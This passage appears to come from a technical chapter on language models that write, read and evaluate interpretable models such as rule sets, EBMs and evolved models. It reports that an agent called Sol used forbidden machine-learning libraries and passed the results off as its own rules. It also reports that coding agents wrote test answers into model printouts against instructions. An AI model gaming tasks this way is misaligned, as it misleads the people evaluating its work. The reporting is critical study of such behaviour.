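In the earlier SLIPPER example, a rule with p = 0.20 and q = 0.05 got a score of 0.69, and the reweighting left p and q both at 0.10.

The test in step 4 compares √p − √q with the gap between √P and √Q, where P and Q are the total weights of all "yes" and all "no" cases. At the start P and Q are both 0.5, so the gap is 0 and the rule passes with 0.22. After the reweighting P is 0.42 and Q is 0.58, so the next rule must score above 0.11. A rule with p = 0.10 and q = 0.05 scores 0.09, and the harness rejects it even though it covers twice as much "yes" weight as "no" weight. The harness instead lowers the default score by 0.16, which makes P and Q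 equal again, so the same rule would pass if the language model proposed it in the next round.

One published run used Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. The first rule covered married people aged 30 or over with at least a bachelor's degree who worked at least 40 hours a week. The language model tested conditions with a tool that returns p and q, the shares of the "yes" and "no" weight that a condition covers. Adding the age limit cut q from 0.021 to 0.016 and left p at 0.141. The language model also tried "capital gains above $7,000", which had a p of 0.100 and a q of 0. This rule scored higher on the harness's measure, 0.32 against 0.25, but the language model returned the longer rule.

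### Accuracy on tables

Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on the eight tables from their comparison of classical learners, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model. To compare the rule-writing fairly, they first limited SLIPPER to 100 sampled cases per round, the same limit as CLIPPER. CLIPPER had the lower average error at all nine training sizes, for example 22.5 per cent against SLIPPER's 23.4 with 1,200 training cases.

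SLIPPER doesn't need that limit, because a search program can go through every case. Giving the language model more rows did not make up the difference. On a separate set of tables, raising the sample from 100 to 400 cases slightly increased the error. Summaries of the full data worked better. In the "hints" version, the prompt also lists the best single condition for each feature, which SLIPPER's search finds. These are the average percentages of wrong predictions on the seven larger datasets:

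| Method | 100 cases | 250 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER with the p-and-q tool | 24.8 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 22.2 |
| CLIPPER with hints | 25.1 | 23.2 | 22.3 | 21.7 | 21.6 |
| SLIPPER, searching all cases | 26.2 | 23.9 | 22.4 | 22.0 | 21.3 |
| Whole rule set from one prompt | 25.4 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 24.8 | 24.2 |

Without hints, CLIPPER outperforms SLIPPER with up to about 500 training cases. With hints, it outperforms SLIPPER at every training-set size except 2,000. The version with hints is a hybrid, since it relies partly on classical search.

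CLIPPER and SLIPPER differ by at most 14 cases in a thousand, and CLIPPER is no more accurate than the boosted stumps (fifteen one-split trees) from the earlier comparison. With hints, CLIPPER got 22.5 per cent wrong on all eight datasets with 250 cases, and the stumps got 22.4 per cent wrong. Both got 21.7 per cent wrong on the seven larger datasets with 1,200 cases. An analyst with an ordinary table therefore has little reason to choose CLIPPER over the stumps for accuracy.

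### Where the advantage comes from

A language model can use background knowledge that a search program lacks, such as that education tends to raise income. To measure how much this helps, Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of datasets, features, categories and outcomes with meaningless codes. With 250 training cases, CLIPPER's average error over the eight datasets rose from 22.7 to 23.8 per cent, which is worse than SLIPPER's 23.1 per cent.

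Building the model step by step also matters. When the language model had to write a complete classifier in one prompt, the error was higher at every size, and using more than 250 training cases didn't lower it further. Boosting itself seems less important, because a simpler loop that removes the cases each rule covers and then prompts for another rule did about as well. The choice of language model didn't matter much either. Six models, including a small open one, gave errors between 23.3 and 24.8 per cent.

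The harness made more difference to small models. Flash-Lite had an error of 23.5 per cent inside CLIPPER and 26.8 per cent working alone as a general coding agent, free to run programs on all 250 cases. Larger models did well as agents, with errors between 22.9 and 24.2 per cent. A CLIPPER run costs about $0.04, compared with $0.39 to $1.02 for the agents whose prices Kumar and colleagues give.

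The best agent, OpenAI's Sol, first reached an error of 20.7 per cent, well ahead of everything else. The instructions required a short sequence of if-then rules with no imported libraries, and Sol's answers complied. But in 10 of its 24 runs, Sol downloaded standard machine-learning software. In one of these runs it fitted a decision tree and copied the splits as if-then rules. Kumar and colleagues call this specification gaming, because they wanted to know how well the model itself writes rules. After they explicitly banned existing learners, Sol's error rose to 22.9 per cent.

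A clinic that only wants an accurate, readable model has no reason to forbid a capable agent from running classical methods and writing out the result. This approach gave the lowest error in the study, though from only three training samples per dataset. The clinic does need to know that the agent worked this way, because an agent that tries many methods can pick one that did well by chance. Keeping the agent's scripts would let the clinic see what it did, and testing the final rules on cases the agent never had access to would help rule out luck.

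### Rules for text

CLIPPER's gains are much larger on text, where a rule can search for any pattern of characters. On five datasets of spam and of product, film and restaurant reviews, with 750 training texts, CLIPPER's average error was 14.8 per cent, compared with 21.3 per cent for a decision tree with hierarchical shrinkage and 26.0 per cent for SLIPPER. When CLIPPER, like SLIPPER, could test only for the presence or absence of single words, its error rose only to 16.4 per cent, so most of the gain comes from choosing better words. The results do not include a plain linear model on word counts, which easily beat small trees on film reviews in the Aug-imodel experiments, so CLIPPER's lead over the best simple text model is probably smaller than its lead over these baselines.

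Written rules can also extract values, for example by finding the digits before "-year-old" in a patient's notes. On ten kinds of medical value, CLIPPER's functions scored 93.7 out of 100 on F1. Patterns that the researchers wrote with Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, scored 95.3.

In *RuleChef* (Kovács, Verdha and Recski, 2026), a language model writes a complete set of text patterns from a task description and labelled examples, then revises the set in response to the mistakes the patterns make. RuleChef groups these mistakes by type and gives the language model a sample of each. It keeps a revision only if the rules do no worse overall, or become more precise, on labelled data reserved for this check. CLIPPER scores individual rules only on the training cases.

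The check on held-out data improved the rules that Kovács and colleagues built to find personal details in court judgments. They scored details with a regular format, such as dates and case numbers, separately from those that depend on meaning, such as names of people and organisations. Rules written from a single prompt had F1 scores of 74 and 7 on the two groups. Revising them without the check raised the second score to 38 but lowered the first to 63, because the new patterns fitted the mistakes shown in the prompt too closely. With the check, the scores were 84 and 44. On complete judgments, a final set of 22 rules found 72 per cent of the personal details, too few to anonymise documents with the rules alone, while a fine-tuned neural network found 92 per cent.

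RuleChef's rules also leave many inputs unclassified. In a test that sorted bank customers' questions into five topics, 126 rules covered 62.5 per cent of the questions and classified 97.6 per cent of those correctly. Kumar and colleagues ran RuleChef and CLIPPER on the same five topics with the same language model. With 200 training questions, RuleChef's error rate was 39.7 per cent and CLIPPER's was 8.0 per cent. The gap comes largely from questions that no RuleChef rule matched, which the researchers assigned to the most common topic. RuleChef's developers propose passing unmatched questions to a language model, but this comparison didn't test that.

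RuleChef can learn rules from a language model's outputs instead of human labels. After 50 observed answers, the rules could answer about half of the bank's questions in the model's place, with 96 per cent precision.

### Supplying features, penalties or a whole tree

Other methods give the language model a smaller role. *Large Language Models Can Automatically Engineer Features for Few-Shot Tabular Learning* (Han, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) introduces FeatLLM, a method for very small training sets in which the language model only supplies features. The language model reads descriptions of the columns and a few labelled cases, then writes ten conditions for each possible outcome. A second prompt turns the conditions into code, and a linear model learns a weight of zero or more for each condition. FeatLLM repeats this process many times and averages the predictions. Han and colleagues report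 that it beat earlier few-shot methods by 10 per cent on average over 13 datasets.

LLM-Lasso uses the language model only to influence the choice of features. The Lasso is a linear regression that drops features through a penalty, as the elastic net does. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, ask a language model how relevant each feature is, using its name and a description of the task, and vary the penalty accordingly:

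```
minimise  ½ · (sum of squared errors) + λ · sum of wⱼ·|βⱼ|,   with wⱼ = vⱼ^η
```

Here βⱼ is the weight of feature j and vⱼ is the penalty factor that the language model assigns to it, lower for more relevant features. Cross-validation picks η. If the language model gives past absences a factor of 1 and shoe size a factor of 3, then η = 2 makes the penalty on shoe size nine times as heavy as the penalty on past absences. With η = 0 the penalties are equal and the method is the ordinary Lasso.

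Zhang and colleagues say that LLM-Lasso therefore can never do worse than the Lasso, however bad the language model's suggestions are. Strictly, this is true only of the cross-validation score. *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection* (2026) points out that this score varies by chance, so the procedure can rely too heavily on the language model. The risk should be greatest with few cases, when outside knowledge would also be most useful.

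At the other extreme, the language model can write the whole model without any data. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) does this with a single prompt that lists the feature names. Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025), in *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, follow CART more closely. GPT-4o mini proposes a threshold for each feature and estimates the chance of each outcome on either side. A program then calculates the Gini impurity from these estimates and picks a split.

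CART weights the impurity of each side of a split by its number of cases. Those numbers are unknown here, so Carrasco and colleagues use the harmonic mean of the two impurities instead. The harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller value, so it favours lopsided splits, which they intended it to penalise. If one side is 99 per cent "yes" and the other is evenly divided, the harmonic mean is 0.04. A split with 90 per cent "yes" on one side and 90 per cent "no" on the other gets 0.18, which is worse, although it separates the cases far better if the sides are about equal in size.

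These are the shares of correct predictions for trees of up to five levels:

| Dataset | Tree without data | CART with all the data |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Liver damage | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Credit | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Sunny or rainy weather | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Approval of Chile's president, 2024 | 0.42 | 0.73 |

Only the diabetes result is encouraging. Predicting "no damage" for everyone in the liver damage task would be right 88 per cent of the time, judging by the scores of the weakest baselines. The tree for presidential approval would have done better with every answer reversed. GPT-4o mini is an old model, and a newer one might guess better, but the procedure uses no data, so it has no way to detect a bad guess.

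| Method | The language model supplies | The data decide |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Lasso | a penalty factor for each feature | which features stay, their weights, and how far to trust the factors |
| FeatLLM | yes/no features | the weight of each feature |
| CLIPPER | one rule per round | whether to keep the rule, and its score |
| RuleChef | a full rule set and its revisions | whether to keep each revision |
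| Tree without data | the whole tree | nothing |

### How written rules go wrong

Background knowledge can be wrong for the population being studied. When Kumar and colleagues hid the feature names, error fell on two of the eight datasets, from 19.0 to 16.8 per cent for predicting college attendance and from 6.1 to 5.4 for strokes. The names had apparently led the language model to propose plausible conditions that predicted less well, although with ten training samples per dataset some of the difference may be chance. Scoring on the data can reject bad rules, but it cannot supply a good rule that the language model never proposes. If the clinic's absentees are mostly parents of small children and the language model keeps testing age, the column for children may never get a rule. Hints help here because they cover every feature, and with them the college error was 17.2 per cent.

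Background knowledge can be accurate for the data but unacceptable to use in a decision. In a later round on the Adult dataset, the language model tested a rule for husbands aged 35 or over who worked long hours, then returned a different one. A reader could spot "husband" in a rule and object, but could more easily miss the problem with a condition on postcode or job title that the language model chose for similar reasons. Carrasco and colleagues recommend checking such models for fairness across groups and having experts review them.

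The language model's training data may also have included the benchmark datasets and published analyses of them. Hiding the names removes any memory of these along with general knowledge, so that experiment cannot separate the two. Kumar and colleagues therefore added a text dataset whose labels appeared in February 2025, after Flash-Lite's training data ended. The task is to recognise economics abstracts that use machine learning. With 750 training texts, CLIPPER still had the lowest error, 6.9 per cent against 8.4 per cent for SLIPPER. When CLIPPER could use only single words, its error was 9.0 per cent. The result supports the claim for text, though the margin is smaller than on the well-known datasets. There is no equivalent test for tables.

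Repeated runs on the same data can also produce different rules. Kovács and colleagues saw F1 vary by about 3 points between runs of RuleChef, as much as some of the differences they report from single runs. The number of rules varies even more, from 1 to 74 for CLIPPER with both hints and the tool on 2,000 training cases. At $0.04 a run, the clinic can fit twenty models and see which conditions recur. If it then picks the best of the twenty, it needs new cases to measure that model's accuracy.

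A set of clear rules can be too long to follow. FeatLLM's experiments mostly used 200 rules for each outcome, so a yes/no task needs 400, and few people would read them all. CLIPPER's sets are usually manageable, with a median between 4.5 and 13.5 rules depending on the version and the training size. Hints make them longer. With 1,200 cases, they raised the average from 9.5 rules to 15.2 and lowered the error by 0.8 points. A receptionist can still check one decision by hand, as with SLIPPER, but to know in general who will get a call, she has to work out how all fifteen rules overlap.

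A short rule set can be repaired in ways that would be risky with a long one. One RuleChef rule for quantities in court judgments also matched case numbers such as "1432/03". Kovács and colleagues gave one sentence of feedback on that rule and on two other faulty ones, and the language model revised the set in 92 seconds. F1 for quantities rose from 5.7 to 35.6. But F1 for demographic details, which they had not asked it to change, fell by 2.7 points, so the whole set needs testing again after each repair.

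## Having a language model read a fitted model

A language model can also read a finished transparent model and describe it to people. This is most useful for additive models with more curves than anyone will study.

### Reading one curve at a time

Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, introduced a procedure for this and a tool, TalkToEBM, that carries it out:

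1. Fit an EBM and write each shape function out as text. The curves consist of flat steps, so a list of ranges and values describes them exactly.
2. Give the language model a general introduction to the data and the outcome, with an instruction to point out anything abnormal.
3. Give it one curve. Ask it to describe the general pattern first, then ask more specific questions, such as what is most surprising.
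4. Ask for a summary of a few sentences, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for every feature.
5. Put all the summaries into a new prompt, together with a score for each feature's importance, and ask for a description of the whole model or a ranked list of surprises.

For the dental clinic, the text for the wait might look like this, with invented error ranges:

```
Feature: days between booking and appointment
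Type: continuous
Means:        {"0 to 7": 0.0,  "8 to 30": 0.5, "over 30": 1.0}
Lower bounds: {"0 to 7": -0.1, "8 to 30": 0.3, "over 30": 0.5}
Upper bounds: {"0 to 7": 0.1,  "8 to 30": 0.7, "over 30": 1.5}
```

Lengerich and colleagues split the model up partly because of its length. Their model of pneumonia deaths came to 43,592 tokens (words or parts of words), and at the time GPT-4 could take in only 32,000 at once. The longest single curve had 2,345 tokens. Newer language models accept far longer texts, but length also makes it harder for them to give every curve equal attention. The *TalkToEBM* package is still under active development, according to its PyPI page, so its commands will probably change.

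### How accurately GPT-4 read the curves

Bordt and colleagues tested the basic skills on 31 curves from additive models of six datasets:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the curve's value at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly described 9 of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling, though most of the 9 were close to that. Its mistakes in reading values were often on curves with long decimals. If the mistakes were spread evenly, a prediction that needs ten readings would contain at least one mistake about 80 per cent of the time, so a program should look up the values.

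Both papers call their results preliminary, and the tests used 2023 versions of the models. Current models probably read curves better, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of these three tests on any of them.

A language model can also read the right number and draw the wrong conclusion. Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the average risk of an 82-year-old in the pneumonia model. GPT-4 looked up the contribution for that age, 0.29, converted it to a probability, and answered that the patient had a 57.2 per cent chance of dying. Lengerich and colleagues count this answer as correct. The lookup and the arithmetic are right, but GPT-4 left out the model's starting value. EBM curves are centred on zero, so 0.29 only means that the risk is somewhat above average. If one patient in ten dies, the average log-odds is about −2.2. Adding 0.29 gives about −1.9, a risk of 13 per cent.

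When asked for the best straight line through the same curve, GPT-4 gave −0.558 + 0.0039 × age. At age 82, this line gives −0.24, but the curve's value is +0.29. The line stays below zero until age 143.

### The surprises in the pneumonia model

The pneumonia data came from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988 and included 46 features per patient. GPT-4 ranked six curves as the most surprising, including the creatinine curve already described. GPT-4's comments on the other five vary in quality.

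GPT-4 pointed out that the curve for albumin, a blood protein, included negative levels, which are impossible and therefore a data error. It also noted that the predicted risk fell at heart rates between 170 and 200, and that the wide error range there suggested too little data. For bands, a type of immature white blood cell, it flagged a sharp rise in risk between 42 and 62 per cent.

The comment on systolic blood pressure is weaker. GPT-4 called it counterintuitive that risk fell as pressure rose, but very low pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients. For sodium, it suggested that the low risk between 0 and 110 might reflect aggressive treatment of patients with too little sodium. No living patient has a sodium level near 0, so this range probably includes missing values recorded as 0. Lengerich and colleagues attribute part of the albumin curve to the same cause. A doctor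 who accepted GPT-4's explanation might mistake missing data for a treatment effect.

GPT-4's wording could also be ambiguous. It reported "an initial increase in predicted death risk" as albumin rose to about 2.1. Lengerich and colleagues could read this as the difference between missing and measured values, a jump at 1.5, or the gradual rise after that jump, and each reading would require a different repair.

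GPT-4 can also miss problems. Its list leaves out asthma, the best-known fault in models of this dataset, although this version of the model may not have had an asthma term. A short list of surprises therefore doesn't show that the other curves are sound.

The closest evidence on whether such patterns hold in new patients comes from Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*. They had GPT-6 Astra list unexpected relationships in eight stroke models, two of them EBMs. Only 11 per cent of these relationships held in later patients, compared with 6 per cent of random pairs of features.

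### What comes from the curve and what comes from memory

A language model trained on enough text about pneumonia can produce plausible comments on a pneumonia model without seeing it. Lengerich and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to list the surprises in a pneumonia model but did not give it the model. It gave five, with the affected ranges and a score for each, including that current smokers died less often than other patients. GPT-4, given the same prompt, replied that it had no graphs to interpret and offered only general advice.

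The pneumonia records have never been public, though GPT-4 may have learned from published papers about them. It may also have memorised well-known public datasets, so Bordt and colleagues altered some curves to see whether its descriptions would change. In a model of survival on the Titanic, they swapped the contributions for men and women. GPT-4 then described men as more likely to survive and added that this was counterintuitive, so it had read the curve.

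The researchers also turned all the curves upside down in a model that recognises *Iris setosa*, a flower from a dataset GPT-4 had certainly seen. GPT-4's description changed to match, giving the species long, wide petals. *Iris setosa* actually has the shortest and narrowest petals in the dataset, as GPT-4 had said when it read the original curves. In the published part of its second description, GPT-4 recommends validation by an expert but does not mention the contradiction. It read the altered model accurately but failed to notice that the model was wrong, and finding surprises requires noticing such contradictions. Bordt and colleagues call these experiments far from conclusive.

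The way a curve is presented also affects the language model's answer. An analyst can move a curve up or down without changing any prediction, as long as another term offsets the shift. When a curve had both positive and negative values, the language model tended to describe which ranges added or subtracted risk and to neglect the curve's shape. People new to EBM graphs make the same mistake.

### Evolving models for a language model to read

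TalkToEBM leaves the model unchanged and looks for a good way to present it. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) changed the models too, having a coding agent invent new kinds that are both accurate and easy for another language model to understand. They measured ease of understanding by simulatability, here the share of questions about a fitted model that a language model answers correctly from the fitted model's printed text alone.

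The agent works on a single Python file that defines how a model fits data, makes predictions and prints itself. It edits the file, runs the accuracy and simulatability tests, records the scores in a table, and tries another idea. Its instructions were to build new models instead of adjusting known ones, and not to write the test answers into a model. Nine runs with Claude Code and Codex, coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, produced 467 working models. Singh and colleagues compared these with 16 existing ones.

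Singh and colleagues measured accuracy on 65 datasets with numerical outcomes, each cut to at most 1,000 cases and 50 features. They ranked the models by error on each dataset and averaged the ranks on a scale from 0 (best) to 1.

For each simulatability test, a program generates data from a known formula, such as y = 3x₀ + 2x₁ plus noise, and fits the model to it. GPT-4o then receives only the fitted model's printed text and a question. A linear model might print y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01, and the question might be what it predicts when x₀ is 2 and the others are 0. The correct answer is 5.97, and the test allows a small error.

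There are 200 tests in six categories. The pass rates below are for one example from each category, averaged over old and new models:

| Category | Tests | Example | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 32 | Name the most important feature | 97% |
| Point simulation | 43 | Predict a case when 12 features all matter | 24% |
| Sensitivity analysis | 32 | Give the direction of change when a feature rises | 82% |
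| Counterfactual reasoning | 28 | Find the input that produces a target output | 25% |
| Structural understanding | 28 | Judge whether ten operations are enough to compute a prediction | 81% |
| Complex functions | 37 | Predict when two features interact | 50% |

The agent used 43 randomly chosen tests while developing models, and Singh and colleagues kept the other 157 for the final evaluation.

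### What the evolved models achieved

| Model | Average error rank (lower is better) | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 0.16 | 17% |
| HingeEBM (evolved) | 0.19 | 71% |
| TeacherStudentRuleSpline (evolved) | 0.36 | 80% |
| Tree with four leaves (evolved) | 0.59 | 71% |
| Ordinary linear regression | between 0.60 and 0.82 | 69% |

TabPFN has little to print, so its score of 17 per cent is probably close to what GPT-4o can get by guessing. The standard EBM passed 49 per cent of the held-out tests. It predicts well, but its printout grows with the data, and GPT-4o had to read all of it at once instead of one curve at a time. HingeEBM appears to be as accurate as TabPFN and as readable as a linear formula.

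Some evolved models scored well on the development tests because agents had written the answers into the printed text, despite instructions not to. This happened most often in the Codex run with the highest reasoning effort. Singh and colleagues identified these models by their much lower scores on the held-out tests. Among the remaining models, development and held-out scores had a correlation of 0.65, which is somewhat inflated because the models whose scores dropped most had been removed.

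The score also depends on which language model reads the fitted model. Singh and colleagues rescored 41 models on the development tests with GPT-5.4, and the scores correlated at 0.83 with GPT-4o's. But the EBM's score fell to nearly zero and HingeEBM's to 50 per cent. GPT-5.4 often declined to answer when the printout didn't contain the information, whereas GPT-4o guessed and was sometimes right. When GPT-5.4 was the reader during development, the best new models passed 71 to 73 per cent of the held-out tests, barely more than linear regression's 69.

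Readability does not easily explain a few of the held-out results. GPT-4o passed 90 per cent of the tests that required a prediction from seven to nine active features, but only 29 per cent of those with two to four features and a linear formula. Such differences may come from the questions or the allowed error, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

### Better data analysis with the evolved models

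Singh and colleagues then gave ten of the evolved models, as a software package, to agents that analyse data. The test was BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets, each with a research question and an analysis by experts. GPT-4o compared the agents' analyses with the experts' and scored them from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity:

| Agent | Standard tools | With the evolved models | Gain |
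|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.36 | 7.52 | 73% |
| Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.37 | 7.90 | 47% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 6.16 | 8.15 | 32% |
| Codex with GPT-5.3 | 8.09 | 8.73 | 8% |

The prompt drew attention to the new package, and that alone might have raised scores. Singh and colleagues tested this with two controls that kept the wording but replaced the new package with imodels or InterpretML. Copilot's scores changed by between −2.4 and +3.4 per cent, and Codex's rose by just under 3 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the package and its documentation.

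The paper reports an improvement on all 13 datasets for every agent, but its detailed results show Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 falling from 7.9 to 7.7 on one. A bigger concern is that GPT-4o was both the judge here and the reader for which the agents had tuned most of the printouts. Such a judge may favor an analysis that copies a neat list of signed effects. The experts' analyses limit this bias but do not remove it. The benefit for the strongest agent was also small.

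### When the printed model is not the one that predicts

Much of HingeEBM's success comes from printing only part of the model. The first stage is a linear formula in which a feature's slope can change at certain points. If enough of the pattern remains unexplained, a second stage fits an EBM to the residuals. Predictions use the sum of both stages, but the printout shows only the first, simplified to one slope per feature.

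Singh and colleagues give an example with data from y = 2x₀ + 0.5x₁ + f(x₂), where f has a slope of 1.5 above zero and 0.3 below. HingeEBM printed:

```
y = 1.9688*x0 + 0.5194*x1 + 1.5351*x2 - 0.1190
```

They describe 1.5351 as roughly the average effect of x₂, but it is the slope above zero. For a case with x₂ = −2 and the other features at 0, the printed equation gives −3.19, about 2.6 below the true value of −0.6. The full model should be near the true value, because the hidden EBM captures the bend. Anyone using the printout would also expect the output to rise by 1.5 when x₂ increases from −2 to −1, when the true rise is 0.3. The printout is also headed "Ridge Regression", which is not the method that produced it.

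This arrangement is common among the evolved models. Of the ten in the package, the five most accurate have error ranks from 0.19 to 0.36, and at least four of these predict with a forest, boosted trees or an EBM that they do not print. The other five rank between 0.48 and 0.62. Different runs arrived at this arrangement independently. One model, for example, prints a ridge regression and adds a hidden random forest of 100 trees. Such a model is an opaque model with a surrogate, and the surrogate's fidelity is unknown until somebody measures it.

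The held-out tests do not reliably catch this. They use artificial data, much of it generated by linear formulas, where a hidden stage contributes little. The accuracy ranks come from other datasets, where it probably contributes more. Some tests also compare the language model's answer with the formula that generated the data rather than with the fitted model's output, so a simplified equation can pass even if the fitted model predicts something else.

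DualPathSparseSymbolic is described as using a blend of opaque models for "batch prediction" and an equation for a single row. If its code does treat the two cases differently, the same patient could get different predictions alone and in a list. A test on a single case would then compare the equation with itself rather than with the blend.

A shortened printout does not have to be misleading. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes explanations that reveal only part of the true rule behind a positive decision. These partial rules produced no false positives when used alone to make predictions on three lending datasets. Explanations from LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple formula around one case, had false positive rates of 3 to 20 per cent. An even simpler remedy for HingeEBM users is to predict with the first stage alone, print its bends, and measure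 the loss in accuracy.

### Checking a language model's summary

The most direct way to check a language model's summary is to recompute predictions from it. Suppose the summary describes the clinic's wait curve as "the risk rises steadily, by about 0.025 a day". For a 70-year-old with one missed appointment and a wait of 10 days, the fitted model gives a total of −2.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = −1.3, a 21 per cent chance of missing, so the clinic phones. The summary puts the wait's contribution at 0.25 instead of 0.5, which lowers the total to −1.55 and the chance to 18 per cent, so the clinic does not phone. An analyst can do this for a few hundred test patients and count how many decisions change. The comparison must use the output of the model's `predict` command, both for single patients and for the whole table, because the printed text may be a simplification too.

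When a verbal summary can't be converted to a formula, a second language model can use it to predict the fitted model's outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes having an observer predict a model's output on a similar input with and without the explanation, and crediting the explanation only with the improvement. Without that comparison, a summary of a pneumonia model could seem helpful merely because the observer already knows that older patients are more likely to die.

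A second check is to plant a known flaw. The clinic could edit a copy of its EBM so that a wait of more than 30 days lowers the predicted risk, then ask the language model to report anything surprising, without mentioning the change. The clinic should do the same with the unaltered EBM to count false alarms. Liu and Yang's language model, which could only query the models it audited, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but it also reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on clean models. Finding one flaw shows little about whether the language model would find other kinds, so the clinic should plant several, including some small ones.

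The third check separates what the language model read from what it already knew. The analyst replaces the feature names with codes, as Kumar and colleagues did for rule writing, and asks again where each curve rises, falls or jumps. If the description changes, part of it came from the names. Surprises need the reverse test, because judging whether a fall in risk is odd requires knowing what the feature is. The analyst gives the names and the outcome but no curves, and asks for likely surprises. If one of these also appeared in the original summary, such as a comment about smokers, the language model might have written it without reading the fitted model, so the analyst should check it against the curve before passing it on.

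## Having a language model describe patterns in data, and testing what it says

Before it fits any model, the dental clinic might also have a language model look for differences between the booking notes of patients who missed their appointments and those of patients who came. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Divide the notes at random into an exploration half and a hold-out half.
2. Show the language model samples of both kinds of note from the exploration half, and ask for statements that are true more often of one kind, such as "mentions shift work".
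3. Have a language model judge whether each statement is true of each note, and drop the statements that make little difference in the exploration half. Its judgements can be wrong in the same ways as its answers to question features.
4. Test the remaining statements on the hold-out half.

Suppose the hold-out half has 200 notes of each kind, and shift work comes up in 30 notes (15 per cent) from patients who missed and 12 (6 per cent) from patients who came, a difference of 9 percentage points. If shift work had nothing to do with attendance, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 0.3 per cent of the time. This probability, 0.003, is the p-value. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, but whether 0.003 is low enough here depends on how many statements the clinic has tested.

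### Two hundred statements, ten false findings

If the language model proposes 200 statements and none describes a real difference, testing each at the 5 per cent level gives 200 × 0.05 = 10 false findings on average. These will all sound plausible, because the language model writes plausible statements.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 200 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/200 = 0.00025, and the expected number of false findings falls from 10 to 0.05. The shift-work statement would not meet this threshold, although it may well be true.

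A fresh hold-out set allows a less strict correction. If the clinic tests all 200 statements on the exploration half and ten pass, it needs to test only those ten on the hold-out half, at a threshold of 0.05/10 = 0.005. The shift-work statement now passes. Passing the first test by luck doesn't make a false statement more likely to pass the second, because the hold-out notes come from different patients.

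Bonferroni tries to avoid even one false finding. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings, for example to 10 per cent. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

```
p(k) ≤ (k/m) · 0.10
```

and keeps that statement and all those before it. To compare the procedures, suppose that 20 of the 200 statements are true, and that each half of the data is large enough to detect a true one 80 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent level. These are the expected results:

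| Test on the hold-out half | True statements kept | False statements kept |
|---|---|---|
| All 200, no correction | 16 | 9 |
| All 200, Bonferroni | 4 | under 0.1 |
| The 25 that passed on the exploration half, Bonferroni | 6 | under 0.1 |
| The same 25, Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 13 | 0.5 |

The clinic can use the hold-out half only once. If it shows the language model the results, asks for improved statements and tests those on the same notes, the notes have become exploration data.

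### Recovering patterns that researchers already know

Researchers test the proposals on datasets whose true pattern they know. Singh and colleagues did this with iPrompt, their method of searching for a sentence that describes a dataset. It varied its best candidates by cutting each one off at a random point and having GPT-J write a new ending, so "Combine the numbers" might become "Combine both arguments".

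Without iPrompt's search, GPT-J's top description was correct on 3 per cent of the mathematics datasets, compared with 60 per cent for iPrompt and 13 per cent for an earlier method that swaps individual words. The measure was lenient, because a description of an addition task counted as correct if it contained a keyword such as "add" or "sum". The descriptions also helped GPT-3, which scored 62 per cent on the mathematics tasks with iPrompt's descriptions, 76 per cent with the true ones and 28 per cent with none. But iPrompt only ranks descriptions, so it returns a top-ranked one even when the data contain no pattern.

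Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, trained GPT-3 to propose differences between two collections of texts, and trained a second model to check how often each proposal held in a larger sample. On 54 classification tasks, their best system's description resembled the human one 76 per cent of the time. A smaller GPT-3 without the extra training or the check did so 7 per cent of the time.

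The success rate was much lower on a harder test. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, built 300 artificial problems in which two collections differ in two ways, only one of which is relevant to the user's stated goal. For example, one collection is all in English and the other all in French, and the first is also more often about sport. If the goal is to compare topics, only the difference about sport counts. With GPT-4 as the proposer, their system, D5, produced a statement equivalent to the relevant difference in 27 per cent of the problems. This fell to 8 per cent without the step that scores each statement on the data, and to 15 per cent without the stated goal. Newer language models would probably do better, but scoring made a large difference for both proposers in the main comparison.

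### Testing statements about real data

D5 also produced 3,296 statements about 675 real pairs of collections. Because human judgements are expensive, the team tested only 21 of these statements, paying people about $1,500 in total to judge each one on fewer than 200 hold-out texts. Thirteen remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10 per cent. The team had picked the 21 partly because they were likely to pass, so the result does not show that about 60 per cent of all 3,296 are true.

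The differences also shrank under human judgement. Reviewers of Air Canada's low-price subsidiary complained about legroom more often than reviewers of the main airline, by 38 percentage points according to the language model and 16 according to people. The differences for the other four statements that the paper discusses in detail shrank too. The language model's figures came from the exploration half of the data, as did the statements themselves, so some shrinkage is expected from choosing and measuring on the same data.

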